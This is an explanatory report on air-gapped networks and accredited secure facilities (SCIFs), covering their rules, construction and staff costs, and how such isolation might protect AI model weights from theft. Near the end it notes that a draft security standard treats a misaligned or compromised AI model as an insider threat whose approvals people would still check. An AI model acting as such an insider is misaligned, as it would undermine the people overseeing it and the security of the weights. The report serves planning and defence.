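# What air-gapped networks and accredited secure facilities cost, and how they have been breached

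## What are air gaps and SCIFs, and what are they meant to stop?

An air gap is the lack of any connection, by cable or radio, between a computer or network and outside networks such as the internet or an office network. People have to carry files across it, usually on a USB drive or a disc. A Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF (said "skiff"), is a room or building that a US intelligence agency has formally approved, or accredited, for handling the government's most closely held intelligence. Armed forces, weapons makers and the operators of power stations and factories use air gaps. SCIFs belong to the US government and its contractors. In the last few years, security researchers have also asked how far companies building the most capable AI models should isolate their systems, since each company's most valuable possession is a set of files that a thief could copy.

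Air gaps and SCIFs are often used together, but either can exist without the other. An air gap removes a network's connections to the outside, while a SCIF is a room hardened against burglars, eavesdroppers and bugs. A factory can air-gap its control computers in a building with an ordinary lock on the door, without involving an intelligence agency. SCIFs can also contain telephones and computers that connect to the outside, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), the working manual for builders and security officers, has a chapter on such equipment. It requires, for example, that unclassified telephones transmit no sound from the room while on the hook, and that staff disconnect cameras used for unclassified video calls when the call is over.

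### What counts as an air gap

Engineers disagree about exactly what "air gap" means. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) comes from a mailing list discussion at the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and the companies that issue web certificates agree their security rules. The discussion started from an established definition, in which two systems have no physical connection and any data that passes between them is moved by hand. One participant proposed adding "or wirelessly", because a computer with working Wi-Fi could otherwise meet the definition. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, a reference page for IT staff, already rules out both kinds of link. In an older government usage, given in NIST's *logical perimeter*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, "air gap" is the common name for the point where a responsible person reviews a system's output before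 it goes any further. A system can have an air gap in this sense and still be connected by cable, so it is worth checking which sense a vendor or an official means.

An air-gapped network can be very large. The best-known examples are two American networks that reach sites around the world. SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network) carries military traffic classified up to Secret, and JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System) carries Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. Both use the same protocols as the internet, so their users have email and web pages.

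Encryption lets a classified network connect distant sites without its own long-distance lines. A device at the edge of each site scrambles all data before it leaves, and only a matching device at another site can unscramble it. The lines in between may belong to a commercial carrier, which cannot read the data. Over shorter distances, an agency can protect the cable itself instead. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires any unencrypted cable that carries compartmented intelligence between two SCIFs to run inside a "protected distribution system", which is cabling with physical safeguards built to a separate national standard. "Off the internet" therefore means that no ordinary route leads from an internet computer to a machine on the classified network, even if the network uses commercial lines. The separation is not absolute, because agencies run filtered gateways,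 known as cross-domain solutions, between networks of different sensitivity.

### What a SCIF is built to do

This intelligence is called Sensitive Compartmented Information, or SCI. Agencies divide it into compartments, and even a person with a high clearance sees only the compartments that officials have briefed them on. The governing rule is Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). It requires agencies to process, store, use and discuss SCI only in accredited SCIFs, and to follow the same security requirements. The directive is only a few pages long, so the requirements are in the same office's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), and the construction detail is in the Center's manual.

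Much of that detail concerns ordinary building work. The suggested standard wall has three layers of five-eighths-inch plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound-absorbing fill and sealant, and it runs from the true floor to the true ceiling instead of stopping at the ceiling tiles. The wall also needs steel mesh or plywood if staff leave intelligence out on desks and shelves ("open storage") and the surrounding site adds no guards, fences or controlled doors of its own. Vents larger than 96 square inches generally need steel bars or grilles. The facility has one main entrance, with an approved combination lock.

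A person outside a SCIF may faintly hear loud speech but must not be able to understand it. Conference rooms with loudspeakers must meet a stricter sound grade. Under the manual, the ideal entry check is recognition by a cleared colleague at the door. An automatic system must check two of a badge, a PIN and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. It may let in the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 attempts. When an alarm sounds in a SCIF inside the United States, responders have 15 minutes to arrive, or five minutes if the SCIF uses open storage and the site lacks the outer layers of security.

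Electronic equipment gives off stray radio waves and electrical noise, and some of it carries traces of the data inside the machine. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of these unintentional signals. A briefing for builders from the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME) lists the usual remedies: metal foil in the walls, special doors, filters on the power supply, and non-conducting breaks in metal pipes that might otherwise carry a signal out of the room. Devices that transmit deliberately are also a concern, so phones, recorders and anything else with a radio need specific approval. Personally owned devices may not process SCI.

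The official standard for SCIFs is not designed to stop every kind of eavesdropping. The manual calls for radio shielding when a TEMPEST specialist finds that a particular site needs it, so not every SCIF is shielded. Its chapter on sound says the standard guards against people overhearing by accident, and is not intended to defeat someone who sets out to capture sound with instruments. Fisher (2026), who manages facility security at the aerospace company Honeywell, claims much more than these documents support in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, describing a properly built SCIF as a small fortress, immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping. Fisher is more reliable on what secure areas look like. Most resemble offices, apart from the heavy doors and the missing phones, and American private companies have more than ten thousand of them, counting types less strict than a SCIF.

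### Who accredits a SCIF

The head of each intelligence agency can accredit SCIFs and may delegate that power to one named Accrediting Official. Before construction starts, that official approves the design and a security plan for the site, and a government TEMPEST specialist reviews the drawings. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist* includes questions about whether foreign nationals will work elsewhere in the building and whether any of them could touch the SCIF's outer walls, floor or ceiling.

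Once the room is finished, the Accrediting Official or a deputy inspects it and issues a letter of accreditation. Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010), the letter records what kinds of storage and discussion are allowed in the room and any requirements the agency has waived. A different official has to approve the waivers. Every other intelligence agency must accept a SCIF without waivers. Inspections continue at least every five years, and an Accrediting Official who finds conditions unsatisfactory can suspend the accreditation and close the room.

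The letter covers the room, but not the computers or any isolated network a company may install there. According to SAME, staff can usually install classified networks only after the room is accredited, and each network then needs its own accreditation, sometimes from a different official.

The standard for SCIFs is changing. Older SCIFs could keep operating under the rules in force when they were last accredited. According to Fisher, the Director of National Intelligence ordered in January 2025 that all of them meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield reports in *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the compliance plans contractors had built around that date on 4 May 2026. By its account, no uniform deadline remains, though Fisher's July 2026 article still gives the old one. The 2021 edition of the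 manual stays in force until a revision appears.

### Three things an attacker needs

To steal data from a computer, an attacker usually needs a way in, a way to send instructions to whatever they have placed there, and a way to get the data out. An internet connection can provide all three. A malicious email installs a program, which contacts a server for instructions and sends the stolen files out over the same connection. The attacker can work from another country, watch what happens and correct mistakes along the way.

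An air gap removes the network connection that an attacker would otherwise use to get in, send instructions and take data out, so the attacker must find a separate way to do each. The way in might be a USB drive, a bribed employee, or a component that someone altered before delivery. Sending instructions is harder. The attacker must either write them into the program beforehand, guessing at what it will find, or send them in later by the same slow route. Getting data out requires a drive or a person travelling in the other direction, or a signal that escapes from the equipment.

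Some operations don't need both a way in and a way out. Sabotage needs only a way in if the instructions are built in, because nothing has to come back out. An air gap is therefore a weaker defence against destruction than against theft. Eavesdropping on stray signals needs only a way out, if the equipment leaks them without help. A disgruntled employee with a login needs no outside connection, because they are already inside and can choose what to take and carry it out the door.

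A SCIF also limits an attacker's ways in and out, but by physical means. Walls, locks, alarms and checks on construction workers help keep out intruders and hidden microphones, while soundproofing, shielding and rules on phones make it harder to get information out. The building does little to stop an insider with a security clearance, so the defence then depends on procedures, such as controls on the storage media that people carry through the door.

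### What there is to steal from an AI company

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND of how AI companies might keep out thieves, focuses on weights because they combine the computing power, data and research that make a model expensive. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost. To run the model, the thief needs only computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

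This is why a copy of the weights amounts to a full loss. The company still has its original and may not notice the theft. No one can recall stolen weights the way a company can change a stolen password, and the company's usage limits and monitoring do not apply to a copy on somebody else's machines. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

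Weights are also large. Their size is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) multiplied by the storage each one takes. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at 8-bit precision (one byte per parameter) and two at 16-bit precision. The leading American companies do not publish parameter counts for their best models, and in 2024 RAND could say only that frontier models reached terabytes in size and would probably grow.

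RAND treats this bulk as an advantage to the defender, since a very large transfer is easier to spot and block. The size of that advantage depends heavily on the route. A connection of one gigabit per second moves a terabyte in a little over two hours, and a pocket-sized drive can hold that much. A hidden channel carrying a thousand bits per second would need about 250 years to move the same amount. Size does not protect the architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

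Customers, however, expect to reach these models online at any hour, and RAND notes that this limits how far a company can isolate the weights behind a commercial service. This limit does not apply to a copy in storage, or to a model still in training that has no customers yet.

To compare defences, RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each intended to stop most attacks by the class with the same number.

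| Attacker class | Who it describes | Rough ceiling for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | SL4 |
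| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 |

These are expert judgements, not measurements. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and asked them how feasible each method of attack would be for each class of attacker. The published scores are rough averages of their answers, and some of the experts disagreed sharply. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, puts the number of distinct methods at 38 and calls the protections proposed for each level preliminary. A draft standard for SL5 now exists. The classes mark points on a continuum, so a well-funded criminal group may fall between OC3 and OC4. The scales cover only the theft of weights and leave out sabotage, the one kind of attack that can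 succeed across an air gap without anything coming back.

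## What does an accredited secure facility cost to build?

A SCIF usually costs $350 to $1,000 per square foot to build, according to Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025), an article for companies choosing business premises. Fisher puts the cost at several times that of ordinary office space. Most such figures come from firms that build SCIFs or advise on them. The few public government figures suggest the range is about right for a SCIF inside a larger office building but too low for some big government projects.

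### Where the money goes

SCIF walls use ordinary materials, but Bonham and Brown explain in *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* that builders must finish and paint them to their full height, even above the ceiling tiles and below raised floors, so that they show evidence of any intrusion. Doors need a spin-dial combination lock, secure hinges, a closer and an alarm. Builders must protect every opening where a pipe, cable or duct passes through the boundary against intruders, escaping sound and stray signals. Pipes and cables that serve other parts of the building must not cross the SCIF, so a company converting part of an existing office may have to reroute them.

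Adamo Security, a SCIF builder, estimates that using a higher sound rating than necessary for interior walls and doors can add more than 15 percent to a project's total cost (*The top factors and applications that increase the price*, updated 2024). Electrical work costs more where leaked signals are a concern. *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), a briefing for military engineers, lists grounding and separate wiring for unencrypted secrets among the countermeasures.

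The government also tries to prevent anyone from hiding a microphone in the building during construction. Construction Surveillance Technicians, who are US citizens with Top Secret clearances and building experience, watch the work and check that it follows the approved drawings and security plan. Everything that will go into the SCIF, down to the screws, must stay in secure storage after inspection or prior approval. Restrictions on workers' citizenship reduce the number of available workers, which raises the price and can slow the job.

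Prices per square foot cover only construction, so they leave out the running cost of guards, who must be ready to respond to an alarm for as long as the SCIF is open.

### Why small rooms cost more per square foot

Some costs barely depend on the size of the room. Every SCIF needs a design, project management, an intrusion alarm, an access control system and at least one sound-rated door with high-security locks. Halving the size of a 600-square-foot SCIF therefore does not halve its price, as Adamo Security points out. The cost of outer walls depends on their length, which grows more slowly than the floor area. A square room with four times the floor area has only twice the length of wall. The cost of floors, ceilings and any shielding above and below the room is proportional to the area.

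Adamo Security recommends budgeting at least $900 per square foot for a SCIF smaller than 200 square feet, and has seen prices as high as $1,800. At 8,000 square feet, the price can fall below $300 per square foot. A 200-square-foot room at $900 per square foot would cost $180,000, and an 8,000-square-foot facility at $300 would cost $2.4 million. The price also depends on whether the builder can reuse the building's existing heating, plumbing and electrical systems, and on whether the work inside needs backup power.

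### The Army's costing method

The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), also called Engineering and Construction Bulletin 2012-29, gives a way to estimate the cost of a SCIF before anyone has designed it. The method starts from the price per square foot of an ordinary administrative building. A planner chooses one option for each of five attributes, adds up the matching factors and multiplies the total by that price. The result is the extra cost of making the space a SCIF. The planner does this once for construction and once for "security administration", the security labour that the project needs.

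| Attribute | Options | Construction factor | Security factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area (square feet) | Up to 5,000 / 5,000 to 50,000 / over 50,000 | 0.60 / 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.30 / 0.20 |
| Risk from technical spying | Highest / middle / lowest category | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.90 / 0.70 / 0.50 |
| Radio shielding | Required / not required | 1.00 / 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| Location | US / friendly country / unfriendly country | 0 / 0.20 / 0.50 | 0 / 0.80 / 1.00 |
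| Security staff | US / available near an overseas site / sent from elsewhere | 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0 / 0.40 / 0.90 |

One worked example in the bulletin is a 43,400-square-foot brigade headquarters in the United States with a 7,500-square-foot SCIF, a low or medium threat and no shielding. The construction factors are 0.40 for size, 0.30 for an unshielded room (which still needs sound protection) and 0.10 for labour, for a total of 0.80. The security factors total 0.90. With a baseline of $252.40 per square foot, construction adds about $202 per square foot and security about $227, which brings the SCIF to $3.2 million. The headquarters alone costs just under $7 million, so the SCIF adds 46 percent to the cost of the building for 17 percent of its floor area.

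Security labour costs more than the extra construction even in this low-risk case, and the difference is larger abroad. In a friendly foreign country, the same SCIF needs $1.9 million of extra construction and almost $4 million of security administration.

USACE intended the method for early budgets, which would be refined once a project had a security plan. The bulletin expired in 2014 and its prices date from 2012, so the proportions are more useful today than the dollar amounts.

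### Checking the range against government figures

In the headquarters example, USACE allows $161 per square foot for the building. SCIF costs add $429, for a total of about $590, which is between three and four times the price of the rest of the building. This fits Fisher's "several times" and falls within Area Development's range, though these are 2012 prices and the same work would cost more now.

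A recent military project has a higher budget per square foot. ENR's *Corps of Engineers Advances $986M San Antonio Cyber Center* reports that USACE plans to spend $986 million on a cyber and intelligence centre of about 600,000 square feet and a separate utility plant. That is roughly $1,640 per square foot of the main building. The budget includes the plant and any space that is not a SCIF, so it is a poor guide to the cost of SCIF construction alone.

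Prices also differ because they include different things. DoD (2026), the Pentagon's pricing guide for military buildings, includes the conduits for an intrusion alarm in its standard building costs, but not the alarm's installation. It also excludes cybersecurity, supervision and some design costs. A builder's quote for converting an existing office does not have to cover the surrounding building.

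For a SCIF of 10,000 square feet, these rates give the following totals:

| Basis | Per square foot | 10,000 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Area Development, general range | $350 to $1,000 | $3.5 million to $10 million |
| Adamo Security, average conversion of existing space, 2024 | $600 to $750 | $6 million to $7.5 million |
| USACE headquarters example, 2012 prices | About $590 | $5.9 million |
| The same example with radio shielding | About $790 | $7.9 million |
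| ENR, whole San Antonio project | About $1,640 | $16.4 million |

The government may have better figures that it has not made public. GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, found that even the government's central database of SCIFs was incomplete. Congress (2025) later gave the head of each intelligence agency 180 days to estimate what it would cost the government to make the agency's SCIFs comply with ICD 705. The estimates go to congressional committees, and the law does not require anyone to publish them.

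### Radio shielding and the disputed 2025 revision

Shielding is the most expensive choice in the USACE method for a site in the United States. It raises the construction factor from 0.30 to 1.00 and the security factor from 0.10 to 0.20. In the headquarters example, that would add another $202 per square foot, or $1.5 million for the SCIF.

Accounts differ on whether every SCIF now needs shielding. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) describe a rewritten ICD 705 in *Leasing SCIF Space*, a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight. They write that it requires shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors, along with shielded cables, filtered power lines and honeycomb steel panels on all sides. They expect many existing SCIFs, perhaps most, to need a complete rebuild. *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges*, a Bisnow property news article that draws on the same lawyers, dates the change to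 March 2025.

The official documents do not support this account. The directive on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's website is still the 2010 text, with a technical amendment about which office is responsible for security. Brown and colleagues describe the January 2025 order as ending permission to reaccredit older SCIFs under older standards, which is different from a new shielding rule. The 2021 manual is still in force and a revision is pending, so the lawyers may have described expected changes as if they already applied.

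The manual leaves shielding to a TEMPEST specialist's judgement, but individual services can be stricter. Adamo Security reports that the Navy has required shielding since July 2023 in all its new and renovated SCIFs and in SCIFs that support Navy missions.

Leaving out shielding to save money is still risky because the coming revision may apply to SCIFs that are already accredited. Stolley and colleagues warn that altering an old room can cost more than rebuilding it. Area Development expects some companies to strip their SCIFs back to the building's shell.

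### Waiting for accreditation

Accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Area Development and Stolley and colleagues. Cushman & Wakefield estimates 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. These estimates are hard to reconcile unless much of the accreditation work happens during construction, which is plausible because the Accrediting Official is involved from the design stage. A company can expect to wait at least a year, and quite possibly two. Area Development warned in early 2025 that accreditation times could double to between 24 and 36 months, but it expected companies to rush to meet a deadline that the government has since dropped.

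Some of the delay is hard to plan for. Bonham and Brown note that Accrediting Officials interpret the same rules differently, so a design that satisfied one may not satisfy the next. After construction, an official may grant interim accreditation so that staff can install furniture and computers. From then on, everyone who enters must have the right clearance or a cleared escort, so fixing any remaining building faults takes longer.

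To get a facility accredited, a company also needs an Accrediting Official to sponsor the project and normally a classified contract to justify it. Bisnow quotes a property broker whose clients negotiate a lease in advance and sign it only once they have won the contract. A private AI company without such a contract could build to the SCIF standard, but the facility would not be accredited.

Accredited space is scarce enough that the Pentagon plans to build about 50 mobile SCIFs and send them where companies need them, according to *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* (Harper, 2026). Officials said that many firms with useful technology had no ready access to a place for classified work. Some companies rent instead, although Area Development notes that there are few providers, prices are high and some agencies forbid renting. One landlord in northern Virginia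 specialises in secure buildings and keeps them almost fully let at all times, according to the broker in Bisnow's article.

### From a secure room to an AI data centre

The same rates give a first guess for an AI data centre. One million square feet would cost $350 million to $1 billion using Area Development's range, or about $1.6 billion at the San Antonio rate. None of these sums includes the AI chips. The secure building could be a small share of a real site's budget, because the chips and the power supply are also major expenses.

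But office prices may be misleading for data centres. Offices need modest amounts of air and electricity, while a data centre needs large ducts or pipes to carry heat away, and builders have to secure the opening each one makes. If the data centre needs radio shielding, air has to pass through metal vents that block radio waves, and the filters on the power lines must carry the machines' full current. These costs depend more on how much electricity the site uses than on its floor area, so an estimate based on office prices per square foot could be far too low.

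Other differences would make a data centre cheaper. A machine hall needs less soundproofing than a conference room because few people hold secret conversations there. A large hall also spreads the fixed costs over more floor space, and USACE's size factor for construction halves from the smallest SCIFs to the largest. A company could save more by building only part of the site to SCIF standard, if the weights never left that part in readable form.

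*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal for a national security programme, gives a much larger estimate for facilities that would meet SL5, putting the cost of building them at full scale in the tens of billions of dollars. Sella Nevo, who wrote the proposal, also co-wrote RAND's study of model weights. The government would own these data centres and run them with private partners, much as it runs its national laboratories. Nevo does not itemise the sum or specify whether it includes chips and power plants.

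Secure rooms alone are unlikely to account for so much. At $1,000 per square foot, $10 billion would pay for ten million square feet of SCIF. The rest of Nevo's estimate presumably covers the data centres and protections that an ordinary SCIF lacks. The estimate is also for something nobody has yet designed. Nevo argues that no existing facility can make full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against the most capable states. The proposal therefore begins with a feasibility study, followed by small pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones from scratch.

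## What does isolation cost the people who work behind it?

Building a secure room is a one-time expense, but the people who work in it lose time every working day. They cannot search the web, take a call or work from home, and new colleagues cannot start until someone has vetted them. No reliable figure exists for the total loss. The evidence consists of a few studies of American government staff, South Korea's experience of keeping financial firms' internal networks off the internet, and a good deal of testimony. For an AI developer, slower research would probably be a far greater loss than the staff time.

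### A day in a SCIF

Most US intelligence employees work in SCIFs, according to Federal News Network. They leave their phones outside. *Reimagining the SCIF Life* (2023), a paper from INSA, a membership body for the intelligence field, recommends that agencies provide phone lockers that people can reach during breaks and some way to read messages from doctors, schools and carers. INSA's executive vice president, John Doyon, told Federal News Network that he could reach his doctor only through a website.

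People with medical devices such as pacemakers or hearing aids may have to register them, under rules that differ between agencies and even between buildings. INSA reports that staff at some sites don't know the local policy, and that people may turn down a visit to avoid the humiliation of the process.

Many SCIFs have no windows. The US Air Force's 90th Cyberspace Operations Squadron writes software for attacking and defending networks. Its deputy director told DefenseScoop that lack of daylight was the top complaint in the unit's staff surveys year after year (*Officials hope software factory for Air Force cyber operations squadron could be*, 2022).

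Someone who needs both the internet and an isolated network has to use two computers and follow a separate procedure to move files between them. INSA says research staff constantly need to do this, and that the process is inefficient and presents different obstacles at each company and agency. Singapore's public hospitals had to adopt a similar arrangement at short notice in July 2018, when they cut staff computers off from the internet after a major cyberattack. Computer Weekly reported that departments that still needed the internet used shared workstations. The Ministry of Health's *Temporary Internet Surfing Separation Implemented At All Public Healthcare Clusters* (2018) warned of inconvenience to patients and staff, and the ministry expected longer waits for consultations and test results.

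Visitors take up other people's time too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), would let only staff with the highest of five company-issued clearances enter a secured area unescorted, and would require two authorised people to be present at all times. Everyone else, including repair technicians, would need a cleared escort throughout, and the company would log everything they did.

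### What researchers have studied

INSA found many studies of remote work but none specifically on intelligence staff with clearances. The Pentagon has not formally evaluated its own programmes either, according to GAO's *Civilian Telework and Remote Work*. Officials told the auditors that telework had maintained or improved productivity and helped with recruitment. They also said it had hurt morale and retention among ineligible employees, which suggests that SCIF work becomes less attractive as other jobs become more flexible.

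The most thorough study is RAND's *Moving to the Unclassified*, by Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues (2018). They reviewed research on telework, examined seven federal agencies whose staff work outside government buildings, and interviewed people at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and analyses satellite images. They found that no law stops intelligence agencies from doing unclassified work outside SCIFs, though an agency's own policies and technology may help or hinder it. Moving such work out of SCIFs could give an agency access to more outside experts, reduce the number of clearances it needs and help it keep staff.

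Weinbaum and colleagues did not promise that agencies would save money, because staff outside the SCIF need remote log-ons, collaboration software and a way to transfer files between systems, which may cost more than the agencies save. They suggested that agencies base the decision on their mission and on whether work could continue in an emergency.

The pandemic soon provided such an emergency. The 90th Squadron had always worked in a SCIF, and when Covid forced its people out, they reread the classification rules and found that they could do a lot of their work elsewhere. Much of the programming is ordinary, even though the target of an operation, or the reason for it, is often secret. The squadron arranged to open an unclassified office in downtown San Antonio in October 2022, with windows and fast internet. *The Future of the IC Workplace* (2021), a paper from MITRE, a non-profit that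 runs research centres for the US government, argued that other crises would disrupt SCIF-only work in the same way.

The squadron's commander also told DefenseScoop that about 78 percent of its military members leave the Air Force when their term ends. He attributed the departures to career rules that prevent people from staying in software development, so the figure is not evidence that the SCIF drives them out.

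Most of the evidence on hiring is testimony. One SCIF manager told an INSA forum that it was very hard to recruit people who could earn much more working from home, without a clearance restricting their private lives. INSA, whose members employ SCIF workers, suggests a bonus of about 25 percent of salary for those who spend at least three-quarters of the month in a SCIF. Nobody has shown that a bonus of this size would solve the problem.

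Software development on isolated networks has received even less attention, and Woepse and Wong (2018) called it a neglected area of research in *Software development challenges with air-gap isolation*. To start measuring how an air gap affects productivity, they surveyed staff at Analytical Graphics, a software company whose developers worked with one every day. A survey at a single company cannot show how much time other developers lose.

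### South Korea's separated networks

After a large computer incident in 2013, South Korean regulators required financial companies to separate their internal networks from outside ones, and physical separation was in place by the end of 2014, according to Asia Economy's *Financial Sector AI Adoption... Authorities Push for Network Separation Regulation Improvement*. Companies had to buy separate hardware for each network. According to a commentary in Asia Economy, *Fintech Network Separation Regulations and the Principle of Technological Neutrality*, the rule made many developers reluctant to join financial technology firms.

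After ten years, the regulator decided that the rule needed an overhaul. In an August 2024 plan, the country's Financial Services Commission (FSC, 2024) described physical separation as a barrier to research and development. It began to exempt generative AI and more kinds of cloud software, provided that companies added other safeguards. In *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026), the FSC predicted that a further relaxation would raise productivity and make it easier to work with overseas offices. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists two more rounds of easing in May and September 2026, this time because isolation was making it harder for companies to use AI to defend themselves against cyberattacks.

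The only figures come from a trade association that was campaigning for exemptions. In *Urgent Need to Ease Network Separation Regulations*, Sung reported the association's claim that separation cost a startup of about 25 people an extra 500 million won (a little over $400,000 at the time) and cut productivity to below 50 percent, but did not explain how the association reached these figures. The regulator is also responsible for security, so its change of course is better evidence that the cost is real, though it does not show how large the cost is.

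### Putting a price on lost time

If 1,000 staff at a company each lost 20 minutes a day to phone lockers, door checks and walks between computers, they would lose about 77,000 hours over 230 working days, worth $23 million at $300 an hour. This estimate depends heavily on the time each person loses, which here is about 4 percent of an eight-hour day. If productivity halved, as the Korean association claimed, the same staff would lose 920,000 hours, worth $276 million.

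Pay could cost more than the lost minutes. If those 1,000 people earned $300,000 each, INSA's suggested bonus would add $75 million a year.

Delays to research can cost even more, because an AI company's chips lose value whether or not anyone is using them well. If the company owns $10 billion of chips that will be worth nothing after four years, they lose an average of almost $7 million in value each day. If slow approvals and data transfers leave the chips idle for three and a half days a year, the company loses as much as it does from the 20 minutes a day. A 10 percent drop in the useful work it gets from the chips would cost $250 million a year.

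The company may also lose ground to competitors. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the *AI 2027* scenario for AI development, assumes that the leading American company is about six months ahead of its Chinese rivals. If isolation slowed that company's progress by 10 percent and its rivals did not slow down, the company would lose about five weeks of its lead each year. Nevo expects companies to underinvest in security partly because a company that spends heavily on it puts itself at a disadvantage unless the other leading companies do the same.

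### What an AI developer would have to give up

AI researchers depend on the outside world more than most office workers do. Much of their software comes from public code packages. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 post by a staff member at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guesses that a list of all the software used by researchers at a leading company would be longer than the post, and that hobbyists maintain many of the items. A company could write its own replacements, but besides the expense, fewer people would use the new tools, so flaws would stay hidden for longer. The company would also have to hire more engineers, any of whom might insert a flaw on purpose.

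Under the draft SL5 standard, researchers would have to wait to use outside datasets. All external data would first go to a separate staging area, where automated tools would look for material designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. People would then review some or all of what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method reliably catches a sophisticated attacker's material, so researchers would face the delay without getting full protection.

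Outside AI services change faster than approval systems can keep up. Korea Times' *Financial sector faces hurdles in AI adoption despite eased network separation rule* describes a large financial company that won an exemption for a service based on OpenAI's GPT-4. It had just finished setting up the system when OpenAI released GPT-5.1, and the company needed to apply again to use the newer model.

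Staffing may be even harder. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the task force behind the draft standard, listed several government practices that she thought would not work for AI companies. She said that clearances take too long, and that a very high share of the technical staff are not US citizens, some of whom may be impossible to replace. Dividing information into compartments, as secret programmes usually do, would carry "prohibitive productivity costs". She added that leading engineers do not want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

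The draft standard addresses some of these objections. Companies would do their own vetting instead of waiting for government clearances, though the draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough. Engineers could stay in cities such as San Francisco, in offices connected to the data centre by encrypted links. Each office would have to follow the relevant parts of ICD 705, so engineers still couldn't work on the isolated network from home.

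In *The Solitary Intelligence Officer*, Mohr (2025) describes working for three years as a Defense Department analyst at a secure site in Colorado, on a team based in Washington. He considers the arrangement a success, but he is one experienced analyst writing about his own job.

### How much slower would research be?

People who have thought about isolation expect it to slow work considerably, but none gives a percentage. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that researchers would wait for permission to run experiments and use tools, and for someone to unlock their workspace after a false alarm. They would not always be able to export their results, because the data might reveal too much about the weights. They would also have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and see less of other teams' work. The author thinks safety research might suffer more than other research, because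 much of it consists of testing the newest models in many ways, and strict security limits who can use those models.

*AI companies aren't planning to secure*, an article from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, also calls SL5 very costly, especially because it would slow development. A footnote describes this as an impression from conversations with security people. Both articles argue for stronger security, so their authors have little reason to exaggerate its drawbacks, but their claims are still informed guesses.

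A company could reduce the uncertainty before it isolates anything. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short post for heads of security, proposes starting with steps that barely affect developers, such as laying extra network cables and leaving them unused. With employees' consent, the company could also record which websites they use, to find out what they would miss behind an air gap.

### Can AI inside the isolated network make up for it?

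AI models now do much of the work that isolation used to slow down. Google and Microsoft were already claiming in 2025 that AI wrote as much as 30 percent of their code, and Nevo noted that one Anthropic developer gave a much higher figure for some projects. A bank behind an air gap loses access to a coding model unless it can get a copy to run itself. An AI developer already has a model and can run it on the isolated network, where the model can answer many questions that staff would otherwise look up online and could write replacements for some public packages.

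The draft SL5 standard is designed with this in mind. One of its main intended users is a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company would get more value from internal research than from selling access to customers, so it could disconnect more easily. Models could write and run experiments in confined parts of the isolated network without full human review of the code, though not in the Weight Enclaves.

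Automation could also reduce the number of people who have to work under these restrictions. In April 2025, Dean estimated that around 2,000 employees at the leading American company would have access to its most important recent research secrets in 2026, and forecast that automation and tighter security would cut this to about 100 by the end of 2027. If each of those 100 people lost 20 minutes a day, the lost time would be worth only $2.3 million a year. A company that still needed thousands of researchers would not get this saving.

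As work gets faster, however, waiting takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a task takes nine hours of work and one hour of waiting for a security approval. The wait is a tenth of the total. If an AI model does the work in one hour, the wait becomes half, and the chips may sit idle during it. A company could let AI models grant some of the approvals, but the draft standard counts a misaligned or compromised model as a form of insider threat, so people would probably still have to check the riskiest requests.

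## How is data moved into and out of an isolated network?

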